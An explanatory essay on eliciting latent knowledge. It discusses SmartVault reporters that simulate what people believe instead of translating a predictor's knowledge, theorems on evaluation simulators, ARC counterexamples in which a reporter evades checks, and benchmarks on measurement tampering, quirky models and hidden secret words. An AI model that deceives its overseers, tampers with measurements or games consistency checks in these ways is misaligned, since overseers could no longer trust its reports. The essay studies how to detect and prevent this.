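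The program still doesn't determine which sum the network computes first. Neither *a* + *b* nor *b* + *c* is among the renderer's inputs, just as "the colours match" isn't in the same-colour task. Code that labels the training images by adding the piles from left to right produces the same labels as code that adds them from right to left, so the network gets no information about the order. The network might also count all the blocks at once. The two logical formulas were a better test of the method because the researchers had trained the intermediate steps into the network.

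## Why does a renderer's truth not test whether a reporter says only what people would believe?

A reporter answers questions from a predictor's internal state, and the main worry is that training might produce a human simulator, which says what people would believe, instead of a direct translator. Checking every answer against a renderer's record would expose a human simulator wherever people are deceived. But training is likely to produce a human simulator only when nobody has such a record, in which case the researcher couldn't have checked the answers.

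### How the two reporters compute their answers

The diamond in a vault comes from a hypothetical scenario that Christiano and colleagues call the SmartVault. The AI system searches through sequences of actions and carries out one whose predicted footage looks good to people, who can't follow the more complicated sequences. The search may therefore find a sequence that stops a robber, or one that puts a picture of the diamond in front of the camera.

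To make the problem precise, they suppose that the predictor uses a Bayes net. This is a set of variables linked by arrows, in which the probabilities for each variable depend on the variables that point to it. The variables could be anything from the voltage on a wire to the diamond's location. The predictor works in three steps:

1. It sets the variables for the earlier footage and the planned actions to their known values.
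2. It computes probabilities for all the other variables.
3. It outputs a prediction of the later footage.

If the footage will show a diamond only because a robber has tampered with the camera, the results of step 2 must reflect the tampering somehow. The people who label the training examples have their own Bayes net, with variables such as "the diamond is in the room".

A direct translator takes the results of step 2, converts them into the variables people use, and reads off the answer. A human simulator ignores most of those results. It uses a copy of the human Bayes net to work out what a person would conclude from the earlier footage, the actions and the predicted later footage alone.

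A reporter that translates the predictor's internal state and one that says what people would believe give the same answers on training questions that people answer correctly, so they have the same loss. Christiano and colleagues find it plausible that training would produce the translator, because the predictor already represents what is going on, but the loss doesn't guarantee it.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* models the predictor as a Bayes net, though real predictors would be much messier. The simplification is reasonable because the paper seeks a training method that works however the predictor reasons. It therefore rejects a method if there is one plausible case in which the method fails. Such a counterexample shows that the method might fail, but not that it usually would.

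### A thousand scenes

Suppose a renderer draws 1,000 films of the vault. In 900 of them, anyone can see whether the diamond is on its pedestal. In the other 100, a thief has taken the diamond, and a screen in front of the camera shows a printed picture of it that deceives every viewer. The list of actions includes the commands that moved the screen, but viewers can't interpret them. The predictor has learned what the commands do, and it represents the diamond's location correctly in all 1,000 films.

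The two reporters' scores depend on who supplies the labels:

| Labels | Films | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The renderer's | All 1,000 | 100% | 90% |
| The viewers' | All 1,000 | 90% | 100% |
| Either (they agree) | The 900 clear ones | 100% | 100% |

Training on the renderer's labels for every film penalises the simulator for its 100 wrong answers. Training on the viewers' labels instead penalises the translator for its correct answers on those films. If training uses only the clear films, the two reporters score the same, so the choice between them has to depend on something other than the labels.

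A few wrong labels would also break a tie in the simulator's favour. If viewers were wrong about nine of the 900 films they considered clear, the simulator would still score 100%, but the translator would drop to 99%. Christiano and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce this problem, such as penalising an answer only when it is clearly worse than an alternative, or checking the few examples that have an unusually large influence on the reporter. They think finding a method that favours the translator when the labels are perfect is more urgent, because such a method would probably still work with a few errors.

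Eliciting latent knowledge is hard because people have only their own labels, and can trust them only in clear cases. Training on the renderer's labels for every film removes that limitation. A reporter that scores 100% under those labels may be a translator, but its score doesn't show what the same training would have produced if the 100 deceptive films had been unlabelled or labelled by viewers. Testing that requires withholding the renderer's labels for those films during training and using them only to score the reporter, as some experiments with unreliable labels do.

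Even the renderer's labels rule out only reporters that simulate people fooled by these particular films. A reporter could simulate a more careful viewer, who has learned which commands move the screen. It would also score 100%, but it would fail on the first trick that this viewer didn't know about.

Christiano and colleagues describe a similar problem with correct labels obtained without a renderer. A trusted person operates the vault, tries to deceive other people, and then labels the result. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator exploits one of them, while an observer happens to check only three others and sees nothing wrong. A reporter that simulates this observer would get the label wrong. But a reporter that simulates someone who checks all hundred would get it right, and would still miss an attack based on physics that no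 person understands.

Having people judge with more and more help doesn't clearly solve this either. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discuss proposals to train on a series of increasingly careful judges in the hope that the reporter will extrapolate to the truth. It might extrapolate only to a judge somewhat better than the best one in training, who can still be deceived. (*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) applies a related idea to language models, by training them on a range of levels of oversight.)

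### Truthful answers and honest answers

So far the predictor has always been right, so reporting the truth has been the same as reporting what the predictor represents. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) defines the two separately using causal influence diagrams, in which arrows show how the variables in an environment affect one another, an agent's decisions and its reward. One diagram describes the actual environment. Another, *M*<sup>A</sup>, describes the environment as the agent represents it, and stands for the agent's beliefs.

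Suppose someone asks about a variable *Y*, such as whether the diamond is on the pedestal. An answer *y* is truthful if *Y* = *y* in the actual environment. It is honest if no other value is more probable according to the agent's own model, given what the agent observes:

Pr<sub>*M*<sup>A</sup></sub>(*Y* = *y* | observations) ≥ Pr<sub>*M*<sup>A</sup></sub>(*Y* = *ŷ* | observations) for every possible value *ŷ*.

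Their example is a football referee who relies on linesmen to judge offside. If the linesmen are right 99% of the time and the referee repeats one of their mistakes, his call is honest but untruthful. His call is also honest but untruthful if he overrules a correct decision because he wrongly believes the linesmen have taken bribes. An answer can also be truthful without being honest, as when a liar is mistaken about the facts and says something true by accident.

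Friedl and colleagues prove that honest and truthful answers coincide for a sufficiently capable agent whose observations determine the answer. They use an earlier result showing that if an agent earns close to the maximum reward under a wide range of changes to its environment, its model can differ from the actual environment only by a limited amount. When that difference is small enough, the agent gives the true value a probability above one half, so its best guess is correct. The theorem covers almost all environments in which the agent's answer affects only its reward and no single way of answering is best under all the changes.

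### Two theorems about evaluators

In practice an evaluator, who may also be mistaken, decides which answers to reward. Friedl and colleagues assume that the agent gets a reward of 1 if its answer matches the evaluator's best guess and 0 otherwise. An agent that always gives the answer the evaluator believes is an evaluation simulator. This concept generalises the human simulator, because the evaluator doesn't have to be a person.

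Their Theorem 5.1 covers evaluators who make learnable mistakes during training. A mistake is learnable if, given what the agent observes, the evaluator's most likely verdict differs from the most likely truth. When evaluators make such mistakes, every agent that is optimal under the training reward is an evaluation simulator. The theorem restricts the environment in the same way as the previous result.

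The agent can learn the viewers' mistakes in the 1,000 films because the list of actions identifies the films with a printed screen. Suppose the viewers instead saw everything correctly but pressed the wrong button on a random 10% of films. Just as many labels would be wrong, but the most likely label for each film would still be the true one, so a truthful agent would do as well as any other. The number of errors therefore matters less than whether they follow a pattern the agent can learn.

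Theorem 5.2 covers an evaluator who makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, as when viewers label only the 900 clear films. It also assumes that the training strategy is indifferent between agents that are optimal in training, meaning that it may produce any of them as far as the developers know. The strategy may then produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent.

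The proof compares two goals: giving the answer most likely to be true and matching the evaluator. In training, the same behaviour is optimal for both. An agent that always aims to match the evaluator is therefore optimal in training, so an indifferent strategy may produce it. That agent will answer wrongly wherever the evaluator is mistaken.

This result is weaker than the paper's title suggests. It follows almost directly from the definition of indifference, and it shows only that a simulator is possible, not how likely one is. Actual training methods also tend to favour some agents over others with the same loss. The theorem is still useful because it shows that a solution has to favour one equally capable agent over another, and that correct feedback on their answers isn't enough to do so. A strategy can avoid the assumption of indifference by using feedback on how an agent computes its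 answers, which Friedl and colleagues suggest interpretability methods might provide.

Neither theorem applies if the renderer labels every scene on which the agent will ever be used. Friedl and colleagues note that an evaluator who always gives the true value can't make learnable mistakes. Without mistakes, the assumptions of Theorem 5.2 fail too. But they also prove a more general lemma, which covers any two goals that call for the same behaviour in training and very different behaviour elsewhere. If a reporter is trained on the 1,000 films with the renderer's labels and then used in an actual vault, the second goal could be to say what the more careful viewer would believe.

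### Marking truth instead of belief

A renderer records the state of the scene, which may differ from the state the predictor represents. Suppose the predictor is wrong about the diamond in 50 of the 1,000 films. A reporter that passes on exactly what the predictor represents will repeat those mistakes and score 95%. A probe trained on the renderer's labels might instead compute the answer from traces of the footage and the actions in the predictor's activations, much as a probe could compute the far disc's radius from traces of earlier frames. If it scores 98%, it will look like the better reporter, although it disagrees with the predictor in at least 30 films.

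The owner of the diamond might reasonably prefer the probe, since she wants to know where the diamond is. But the probe's advantage comes from labelled examples and may not extend to new kinds of tampering, which she can't label. Those are the cases in which she most needs the information in the predictor. The probe would also mislead her about why the system acted as it did. If the system left a door open because it represented the diamond as safe, a correct report that the diamond was missing wouldn't explain that decision.

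As Friedl and colleagues argue, rewarding truth can still give an agent a reason to be honest, even when some of its beliefs are false. In their example, officials check a referee's calls on video after the match and pay him for each correct one, so his best policy is to report what he thinks most likely. They treat the agent as a single system that answers from its own beliefs. But when the reporter is a separate component added to a predictor, it can earn more reward by doing calculations that the predictor never did.

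Christiano and colleagues don't define knowledge formally, but they list signs that a model knows a fact. One is that some feature of the model's computation reliably correlates with the fact, and that this correlation helps the model achieve a lower loss. A renderer makes the correlation easy to measure, but only an intervention on the model can show whether the correlation helps.

In some rendered scenes she can also mark a reporter against the predictor instead of the record. In the two-disc scene from the beginning, the near disc hides part of a far disc of radius 2. If the near disc is about to move from pixel 6 to pixel 3, and the predictor expects pixels 7 and 8 to be dark afterwards, it is predicting as if the far disc had radius 1. An honest reporter should then answer "1", although the recorded radius is 2. This test needs a question whose answer affects the predicted footage. It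 can't help if the printed screen stays up and the footage will look the same with or without the diamond.

### When translation costs more than simulation

If the answers can't separate the two reporters, training could add a penalty for some other property on which they differ. Such a penalty is called a regularizer. Training then minimises

errors in the answers + *λ* × penalty,

where *λ* sets the penalty's weight. When two reporters answer equally well, the one with the smaller penalty wins.

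A penalty on complexity might favor the translator over the human simulator. The simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason about the vault, while the translator needs only a dictionary that specifies how the predictor represents each human concept. If the predictor's concepts resemble ours, that dictionary should be short.

But the predictor's concepts may not resemble ours, a problem called ontology mismatch. The usual example is a predictor that represents atoms while people think about solid objects. Christiano and colleagues consider such a clean difference in physics unlikely. They worry more about predictors with messy internal variables that don't match any concept people would recognise. As the predictor gets larger, the dictionary may get longer, with no obvious limit, while the complexity of the human simulator stays the same because it depends only on the human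 model. For a large enough predictor, the penalty could then favour the simulator.

They illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. At each step, a live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, and a dead cell comes alive if it has exactly three. Suppose the predictor tracks individual cells, but the people in this world see only the number of live cells in large blocks. The people explain what they see in terms of objects, such as a kind that always moves diagonally. A translator has to store the exact pattern of cells for each kind of object, so its length grows in proportion to the size of the patterns. A simulator only needs a description of how people expect the objects to behave, which grows more slowly.

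Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are five kinds of object, a pattern takes one bit per cell, and a model of how people reason takes 10,000 bits. If each pattern fits in a 5 × 5 square of cells, the dictionary takes 125 bits and translation is much simpler than simulation. If each pattern needs a 100 × 100 square, the dictionary takes 50,000 bits, and simulation is simpler unless the model of how people reason has also become five times as long.

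A penalty on computing time has the same weakness, because a translator may have to examine more of the predictor's variables as their number grows. But to answer even a simple question, the simulator has to work backwards from the footage to its probable causes, which can be very hard. The predictor has already done similar work to make its prediction, and the translator can reuse the results. This advantage may grow with the predictor, because a larger predictor will have worked out more.

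Christiano and colleagues consider this more promising than the penalty on complexity, and they can't rule out a set of training questions that would make the translator reliably faster. But it is difficult to find questions hard enough to slow down the simulator that the translator can still answer. Neither could handle an encrypted message, for example.

Nobody has measured these requirements for a large predictor. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that their example of a predictor that reasons in terms of physics isn't very realistic. They also acknowledge that the physical world has finite complexity, so this kind of dictionary couldn't grow forever.

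In small rendered worlds, translation is clearly simpler for a reporter than simulating a person. For example, the dictionary that turns the far disc's edges into its centre and radius is only two short formulas. To simulate a person looking at the row of pixels, a reporter would need that person's assumptions about typical sizes and about what might lie behind the near disc. The variables on the renderer's list are also ones people already use, so a mismatch can come only from the network.

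Small rendered worlds may also favour translation because a network trained on films of discs has no model of people for the reporter to reuse. A network trained on human writing has learned a great deal about what people would say, which could make simulation much easier. Christiano and colleagues discuss this kind of reuse but give it little weight, because a reporter might learn to simulate people even without it.

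If training finds a translator in such a world, that is evidence that training can find one when translation is easy. Friedl and colleagues don't address the harder case, because they assume the agent and its developers use the same variables. They ask what an honest answer would be if the question concerned something with no counterpart in the agent's model.

### Other penalties

Soon after Christiano and colleagues published their report, the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for new ideas. It received 197 proposals and gave prizes to 32. It also grouped most of the proposals into families and described a counterexample to each. These are three of the penalties from the report and the contest:

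| What training penalises | Why it might hurt the simulator | How the penalty could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Relying on late steps in the predictor's computation | The simulator has to wait for the predicted footage | A bad reporter could stop as soon as it is clear that people will think the diamond is safe |
| Working with many different predictors | The simulator can work with any predictor's footage, but a dictionary fits only one | A bad reporter could check for the expected predictor and give nonsense answers with any other |
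| Abrupt changes in the answer between similar scenes | The simulator's answer flips when a screen goes up too quickly to be caught on camera | A small change in the predictor's activations may stand for a large change in the world, so the translator's answers can be abrupt too |

Another proposal resembles the editing experiments on Othello and Rayworld. Training would involve finding the smallest change to the predictor's state that makes the reporter give a different answer, such as "the diamond is gone". The predictor would then finish its computation from the edited state, and people would judge whether the reporter's other answers still made sense. The hope is that only a translator would pass, because its answers depend on the predictor's representation of the world.

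In the Center's counterexample, the reporter monitors one small part of the predictor's state. If that part looks normal, the reporter simulates a person. If an edit has altered it, the reporter treats the change as a code for "suppose the diamond is gone" and simulates a person who makes that assumption. The smallest successful edit would then write this code, and all the answers would make sense to people. Without a renderer, people can judge only whether the answers are plausible. A researcher with a renderer could also compare the predicted footage with a drawing of the altered scene, which would expose an edit that had changed only the reporter's answers.

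The most interesting proposal for domains without a reference compares answers across many scenes. Suppose some plans repeatedly read the same location in the computer's memory, which looks harmless but can corrupt the camera. For these plans, the predictor assigns a 49% chance to tampering that makes the diamond look safe, and an independent 1% chance to the vault stopping the robber. The diamond will therefore look safe about half the time. People don't know about this effect, so they expect tampering in only 1% of cases. When they see a diamond, they think it about equally likely that the camera was tampered with or that the vault stopped the robber.

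Across these plans, a human simulator will report tampering and a safe diamond with a probability of about 25% each, but almost never both together. If the two were unrelated, they would occur together about 6% of the time. The translator will report 49% for tampering, 1% for a safe diamond and 0.5% for both, as expected if the two were unrelated. A training method could penalise the suspicious correlation in the simulator's reports without anyone knowing the truth about any scene.

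A bad reporter could adjust its answers to hide the pattern, but it would first have to find where people's expectations are wrong. That might take so much computation that translating would be easier. However, a model of intermediate size, much smaller than the predictor, might be enough to find those errors with little computation. Christiano and colleagues say their argument against consistency checks is far from conclusive, and they think some check of this kind may give the translator a large advantage.

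### Training in simulation and using the reporter elsewhere

Since the renderer's labels favour the translator, one could train a reporter on rendered scenes and use it on real ones. The Alignment Research Center also considered this proposal. It worried that sufficiently realistic and varied simulations would be very hard to build, so a predictor trained only on them would perform worse than one trained on the real world. If the predictor learns from both, a reporter that translates in simulation may not translate in the real world.

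Suppose the training set contains the 1,000 rendered films with the renderer's labels and 900 clear films from an actual vault with viewers' labels. One reporter translates on all of them. Another translates when the film looks rendered and simulates a viewer when it looks real. Both score 100% on all 1,900 films, and they differ only when someone puts a printed screen in front of the real camera. The second reporter is plausible because the predictor might represent rendered and real scenes differently. The first reporter would then have to learn a separate translation for each, and simulating viewers of the real films might be simpler than learning the second translation.

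More realistic simulators would make such a split harder to learn. These could be neural networks trained on real recordings to generate footage of a vault. But such a network doesn't come with a readable list of what is in each scene, so someone would first have to elicit that knowledge from it.

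## Have tests with known answers been built that do catch this failure?

A test for human simulators needs an observer who makes systematic mistakes, training labels that this observer could have supplied, and true answers that the experimenters use only for scoring. The model must also represent the truth in the cases that deceive the observer, or there would be nothing to elicit.

One could train the reporter on the 900 clear films of the vault and score it on the other 100, in which a printed screen hides a theft. But a reporter that labeled every unusual film a theft would get all 100 right. The scoring set therefore also needs films that look the same to viewers as these 100 but in which the diamond is safe.

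Researchers have built similar tests for language models. These tests can show whether a particular method produces an honest reporter in practice, which the theorems of Friedl and colleagues do not settle.

### Tampered measurements

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) replaces the human observer with automatic measurements. One of its four text datasets consists of short Python programs in which the vault is a list that initially contains a diamond. A protector and a robber run commands that can add, remove or replace objects. The program then prints three measurements: the greatest shine of any object in the vault, the greatest hardness, and a description that should contain the word "Diamond". In one example, the robber takes the diamond but leaves an equally hard rock, and other commands have rigged the shine reading and the description,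 so all three measurements are positive even though the diamond is gone.

The training set has 5,000 trusted examples, built from 29 command templates that never produce this kind of deception, and 20,000 untrusted examples, which also draw on 76 templates that can. Of the untrusted examples, 40% are real positives, where the measurements are positive and the diamond is safe, and 10% are fake positives, where the measurements are positive but the diamond is gone. The training methods use the measurements for every example but never the diamond's true state in the untrusted ones.

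The researchers score a method by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which here is the probability that a randomly chosen real positive gets a higher score than a randomly chosen fake one. Suppose a method gives three real positives 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two fake ones 0.7 and 0.3. The real positive has the higher score in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. A reporter that only predicted the measurements would give real and fake positives the same score. Its AUROC would be 0.5, no better than guessing, so the test can catch this failure.

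One of the more successful methods uses cases where tampering only partly works. If the description contains "Diamond" but the shine is too low, something has probably interfered with the measurements. The researchers trained a probe to recognise such inconsistent examples, then used it to rank the examples in which all three measurements were positive. This requires no true labels. The method beat the simple baselines on the vault programs and did best of all the methods on stories in which an AI system has to earn a profit and may deceive its auditor. Roger and colleagues give inconsistent accounts of how close the best methods came on the vault programs to a probe trained on the true answers. On a dataset of programs checked by test cases, no method clearly beat the baselines. The models were also poor at predicting the measurements in that dataset, so they may have had little knowledge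 to elicit.

People wrote the 76 templates for the vault programs by hand, so no single rule produces the deceptions. But the best methods could rely on traces left by failed tampering, and a more skilful robber might not leave any. The researchers also removed programs from the scoring set where the diamond was safe but at least one measurement would have been positive without it. A method could therefore score well by detecting tampering, without representing where the diamond is. They accept this because either ability would help to discourage tampering. The question also uses the model's own vocabulary, because "Diamond" is a word in the code. In the stories, the "truth" is GPT-4's judgement of whether the company's account would actually contain the money.

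### Answering as Bob

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, trained the mistakes into the model itself. They fine-tuned a separate copy of each of eight language models on each of twelve sets of two-choice questions, which made 96 models. Each model learns to answer correctly if the prompt mentions Alice and to follow a rule that is often wrong if it mentions Bob. For example, Bob accepts an addition only if the first digit of the result is one too high, and he thinks the largest city in a region is its capital.

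A probe trained only on Alice's prompts could learn to predict either whether a statement is true or what the named person would answer. The two are the same for Alice but not for Bob, so testing the probe on Bob's prompts can show which one it has learned. In the hardest version of the test, the probe is trained on the easiest quarter of the questions with Alice in the prompt, then tested on the hardest quarter with Bob in the prompt.

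Mallen and colleagues report how much of a gap each probe closes:

gap recovered = (AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

The floor is the AUROC of a probe trained to give Bob's answers, and the ceiling is the AUROC of a probe trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts. The best method was logistic regression on pairs of activations, one with each possible answer added to the prompt. When trained on Alice's prompts and tested on Bob's, it recovered 89% of the gap between floor and ceiling. In the hardest version, it recovered about 75% of the gap, with an AUROC of 0.79 against a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87.

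The choice of layer mattered because probes on later layers sometimes followed the model's output instead of the truth. The researchers therefore used the earliest layer at which a probe reached at least 95% of its best improvement over chance on the kind of questions it was trained on. Someone could apply this rule without knowing the true answers to Bob's questions.

They also tested contrast-consistent search (CCS), which finds a direction without labels by looking for one along which a statement and its negation get opposite scores. In the hardest version, CCS recovered 54% of the gap when fitted to Alice's easy questions, but only 15% when fitted to all the questions. Adding the untrustworthy cases made it worse, even though its main advantage is supposed to be that it can learn from unlabelled cases.

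These results are good evidence that a model can keep representing the correct answer while its output follows another rule. But each rule was simple, and a name in the prompt indicated when to use it. The models had also learned in fine-tuning to answer the same kinds of question correctly, which may have made truth unusually easy to find in their activations. And the questions are about cities, sums and reviews, so the model and the experimenters share the relevant concepts.

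### Features more prominent than truth

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) argues that the usual tests of such methods are too easy. In those tests, truth is often the most prominent difference between the examples, true and false examples are equally common, and every question has an answer. The researchers built datasets without these advantages.

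The researchers tested two families of method on Llama 3.1 models. Easy-to-hard methods learn from labels on easier questions, and the one tested here was a probe trained on comparisons between numbers. The unsupervised methods, which use no labels, included CCS, bootstrapped prompting (in which the model's own earlier answers serve as its examples) and a PCA probe (which uses the direction along which the "true" and "false" versions of statements differ most). The researchers also tried combining the two families and pooling the scores of many probes.

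In one dataset, the model had to choose between a correct and an incorrect solution to a maths problem. Adding a remark that a professor favoured one of them, chosen at random, lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Altering the punctuation of one solution changed the accuracy of most methods by less than 5 points, and altering its tense changed it by less than 2. The professor's remark is the closest test to the human-simulator problem, because a method that follows the remark reports what a person believes. But this failure is easier to detect, because the prompt states the belief, which a human simulator would have to infer.

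Other distractions were already in the data without anyone planting them, which makes the methods' failures on them especially worrying. When the task was to judge whether political statements were factually correct, every method except pooled PCA probes followed the statements' political leaning more closely than their accuracy. When the task was to judge whether comments on news sites were sexually explicit, every method except bootstrapped prompting followed toxicity about as closely as explicitness, or more so. No method coped with both datasets.

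### Unbalanced examples and questions without answers

Unbalanced data should be a particular problem for CCS. Before searching for a direction, the method averages the activations for the "true" and "false" versions of the statements separately, and subtracts each average from its own group. If every solution in the training set is wrong, the label "true" is always incorrect, so this subtraction should also remove the difference that CCS relies on. Yet on the maths problems, the CCS and PCA probes did at least as well with only wrong solutions as with a balanced set, though they did significantly worse with only correct ones.

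A more realistic dataset contained sequences of ten computer commands, some of which downloaded and ran malware. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, only the number-comparison probe exceeded an AUROC of 0.75. It reached 0.87 on the 70-billion-parameter model but 0.67 on the 8-billion-parameter one. This probe doesn't learn from the command sequences, so it avoids the imbalance rather than correcting for it. In a post about the study, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues say that performance was already low on balanced data, partly because of features such as length. Which model wrote the commands may also have affected the scores, because 58% of the safe sequences contained a command from a weaker model and none of the malicious ones did.

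The last dataset mixed maths solutions with political opinions that have no objectively correct answer. A good method would give extreme scores to the solutions and middling scores to the opinions. The researchers measured this by the share of variance in the combined scores that came from variation among the maths scores. If half of the solutions score 1, half score −1, and every opinion scores 0, the share is 100%. If the opinions are also split between 1 and −1, it is 50%. Every method stayed below 60%, including some with an AUROC above 0.8 on the maths. Some unsupervised probes had learned to tell maths from politics. Canavan and colleagues explain that bootstrapped prompting ended up marking all the politically liberal answers as correct.

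No method was reliable on all three problems, even though the methods had some help from true labels. The researchers chose the layer on which CCS did best on the unmodified maths problems, and they used the AUROC to decide which end of an unsupervised probe's direction meant "true". This help makes the failures more convincing than the successes. The study doesn't cover methods that fine-tune the model. Its questions about toxicity, malware and arithmetic are in ordinary language, so the methods failed even without a difference in vocabulary. In actual use, without the held-back labels, nobody would have noticed that a probe meant for checking facts was sorting statements by political leaning.

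### Training with better and worse evaluators

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* includes a description of the evaluator in each training example, then after training gives the model the description of a better evaluator than any it was trained with. In one experiment, a user proposes an answer to a one-digit addition problem, and the model has to call it correct or incorrect. A number *s* describes how easily the user sways the evaluator. If the user is wrong, the model's reward is 1 for "incorrect" and *s* for "correct". If the user is right, the reward is 0 for "incorrect" and the larger of 1 and *s* for "correct".

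During training, *s* ranged from 0.5 to 1.5, and the final test used a description of an evaluator with *s* = 0. Models trained with descriptions had a false agreement rate of 21.6% and an accuracy of 73.8%, compared with 47.9% and 51.5% for models trained without them. The results with descriptions are averages over nine training runs. In six, the model learned to respond strongly to the description, and in the other three it kept agreeing with users.

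The reward in this experiment depends on the true sum. Whenever *s* is below 1, the truthful verdict earns the most, whether the user is right or wrong. Training therefore included evaluators who rewarded the truth, and the model only had to behave at *s* = 0 as it had learned to at *s* = 0.5. A test of whether the method elicits knowledge that the questioner lacks would need every evaluator in training to make mistakes that the better evaluator wouldn't. Here, the experimenters know the answers, and the evaluator's bias is a one-line rule described in plain language.

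The other experiment trained a model on political articles with four labelled slants, two progressive and two conservative, and then asked it for an unbiased article. An automated judge gave the model 64.8% for even-handedness, compared with 49.8% for a model trained without the labels. The original model scored 82.0% before any of this training. The method limited the damage from biased training data, but even-handedness isn't a hidden fact the questioner was trying to learn.

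### A secret word

In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B to give hints about a secret word, such as "smile", without ever saying it. The word doesn't appear in the training conversations, so each model had to infer it from the hints.

The researchers tried to recover it with the logit lens, which passes intermediate activations to the model's output layer and lists the most probable words. They also looked for the most active entries in a sparse autoencoder (SAE). The table gives the percentage of models whose word each method found in at least one of ten attempts:

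| Method | Guesses per attempt | Found |
|---|---|---|
| Asking directly | 1 | 0% |
| Starting the model's reply with words like "My secret word is", after three rounds of hints | 1 | 70% |
| Having another language model guess from the hints | 1 | 95% |
| Logit lens | 1 | 35% |
| Logit lens | 5 | 75% |
| SAE | 1 | 35% |
| SAE | 5 | 55% |

The best method didn't need the activations. Cywiński and colleagues give little weight to this result, because a model hiding an objective would be unlikely to give useful hints about it. The interpretability methods also had an advantage, since the researchers chose a layer where they had found the secret often appeared.

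The experiment shows that activations can reveal something the model has learned not to say. It's less informative about human simulators, because nobody in it has a false belief. The questioner lacks the word but can check a suggested word against the hints. The secret is also a single entry in the model's vocabulary, so finding it doesn't require translating between concepts.

### A limited viewer of rendered scenes

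All these tests use text. As of October 2026, a search found no version with rendered scenes in which a simulated viewer sees too little to judge correctly. The closest test is *CARD* (2026), which tests vision-language models on scripted scenes of characters who have to cooperate to get through a gate. A program works out from the layout whether a character can see an event, and the correct answer about the character's knowledge depends only on that, not on whether the event happened. *The 3D-PC* (Linsley, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) also tests whether people and networks can take another viewer's perspective. Both test whether a model can work out what someone else can see, but a test for human simulators has to catch a reporter that answers from the viewer's position when asked for the truth.

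The two discs are enough to specify such a test. The viewer is a program that receives only the final row of pixels and assumes nothing is hidden. The question is whether the far disc has radius 2.

| Use | Near disc | Far disc | Far disc's visible pixels | Viewer's radius | True radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Centre 3, radius 2 | Centre 9, radius 2 | 7–11 | 2 | 2 |
| Training | Centre 3, radius 2 | Centre 9, radius 1 | 8–10 | 1 | 1 |
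| Scoring | Centre 6, radius 2 | Centre 10, radius 1 | 9–11 | 1 | 1 |
| Scoring | Centre 6, radius 2 | Centre 9, radius 2 | 9–11 | 1 | 2 |

The reporter would train only on films that end with a dark pixel on each side of the far disc. The viewer can recognise these from the row and always judges them correctly. The experimenters would score the reporter on pairs like the last two, which end in the same row but have different true radii, and would keep those radii out of training.

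The predictor would receive each film from the start, including the part where the far disc crosses the open table. It would also have to predict the next row without being given the camera's next position. Withholding that position made some of the Rayworld networks of Brodjian and colleagues easier to edit. The predictor would need to retain the radius because a side view could reveal it. Rayworld could serve as the environment if its discs varied in size.

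One would have to check that the predictor retains the disc's radius. *Tracking Is Not Permanence* (2026), a study of how video models represent hidden objects, found that released models had almost lost track of a moving object 0.27 seconds after it disappeared. A predictor trained with a different way of masking the videos kept track of it for 1.1 seconds. In the disc experiment, the predicted side view would show whether the predictor had retained the radius, and the experimenters could leave out films where it hadn't. A probe trained on the true radii in the remaining films would then provide a ceiling.

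The predictor should also learn to output the viewer's answers, much as Roger and colleagues' models learned to predict measurements. Otherwise, a reporter might give the true radius only because the viewer's answer was harder to find in the activations.

A reporter that simulates the viewer gives both films in a pair the same score, so its AUROC is 0.5. This result would be evidence against the method that produced it if the ceiling were close to 1. The researchers would have to choose the layer and all the settings using only the clear films.

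As with the vault films, a high score wouldn't rule out that the reporter is simulating a more careful viewer. The next round could use a viewer who remembers the last five frames, and films in which the near disc has covered part of the far one for more than five frames. If a method scored well when the disc had been covered for less time but fell to 0.5 on these films, while the predictor still retained the radius, the reporter would probably be simulating that viewer.

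Assuming that nothing is hidden is a simple rule, much like Bob's. To avoid relying on such a rule, one could replace the viewer with a small network trained to guess the radius from single rows in which the discs rarely overlap. The network would make systematic mistakes that nobody had written down.

The radius is also easy to translate. Experimenters could make translation harder by replacing the discs with irregular shapes and asking which of fifty named shapes is partly hidden. A reporter would need a separate dictionary entry for each shape, and the experimenters could keep adding shapes until simulating the viewer became easier than translating.

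## What counts as a right answer about intentions, beliefs and values?

A test for human simulators can include a question about the radius of a hidden disc because the program that drew the disc stores its radius. People also want to ask AI systems what they are trying to do, what they believe and whether a plan is good. A simulation program may not store the answers to these questions, even when it seems to. A scripted character may have a variable named "goal", and researchers know which reward they used to train an agent. But these facts describe the script or the training, and the trained network may be pursuing something else.

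### Two goals with the same training record

Suppose a program draws films of a character walking to a gate, and chooses each step by reading a variable set to "gate". If a network learns to predict these films, a probe might read "gate" from its activations. The network would then represent the character's goal, much as it might represent the colour of the character's hat, but we couldn't infer from this what the network itself is pursuing, if anything. If a network learns to control the character by imitating the films, the label still describes only the program that made them, and the network may have learned to walk towards the brightest thing in the picture.

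A known reward has the same limitation. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, discuss agents trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the player avoids obstacles and collects a coin. In the standard levels, the player starts at the left end and the coin is at the right end. Here is a simplified version, with a corridor of ten squares and a reward of 1 for the coin:

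| Level | Agent that pursues the coin | Agent that pursues the right end |
|---|---|---|
| Training: coin on square 10 | Walks to square 10, reward 1 | Walks to square 10, reward 1 |
| New: coin on a ledge above square 4 | Climbs to the ledge, reward 1 | Walks under the ledge to square 10, reward 0 |

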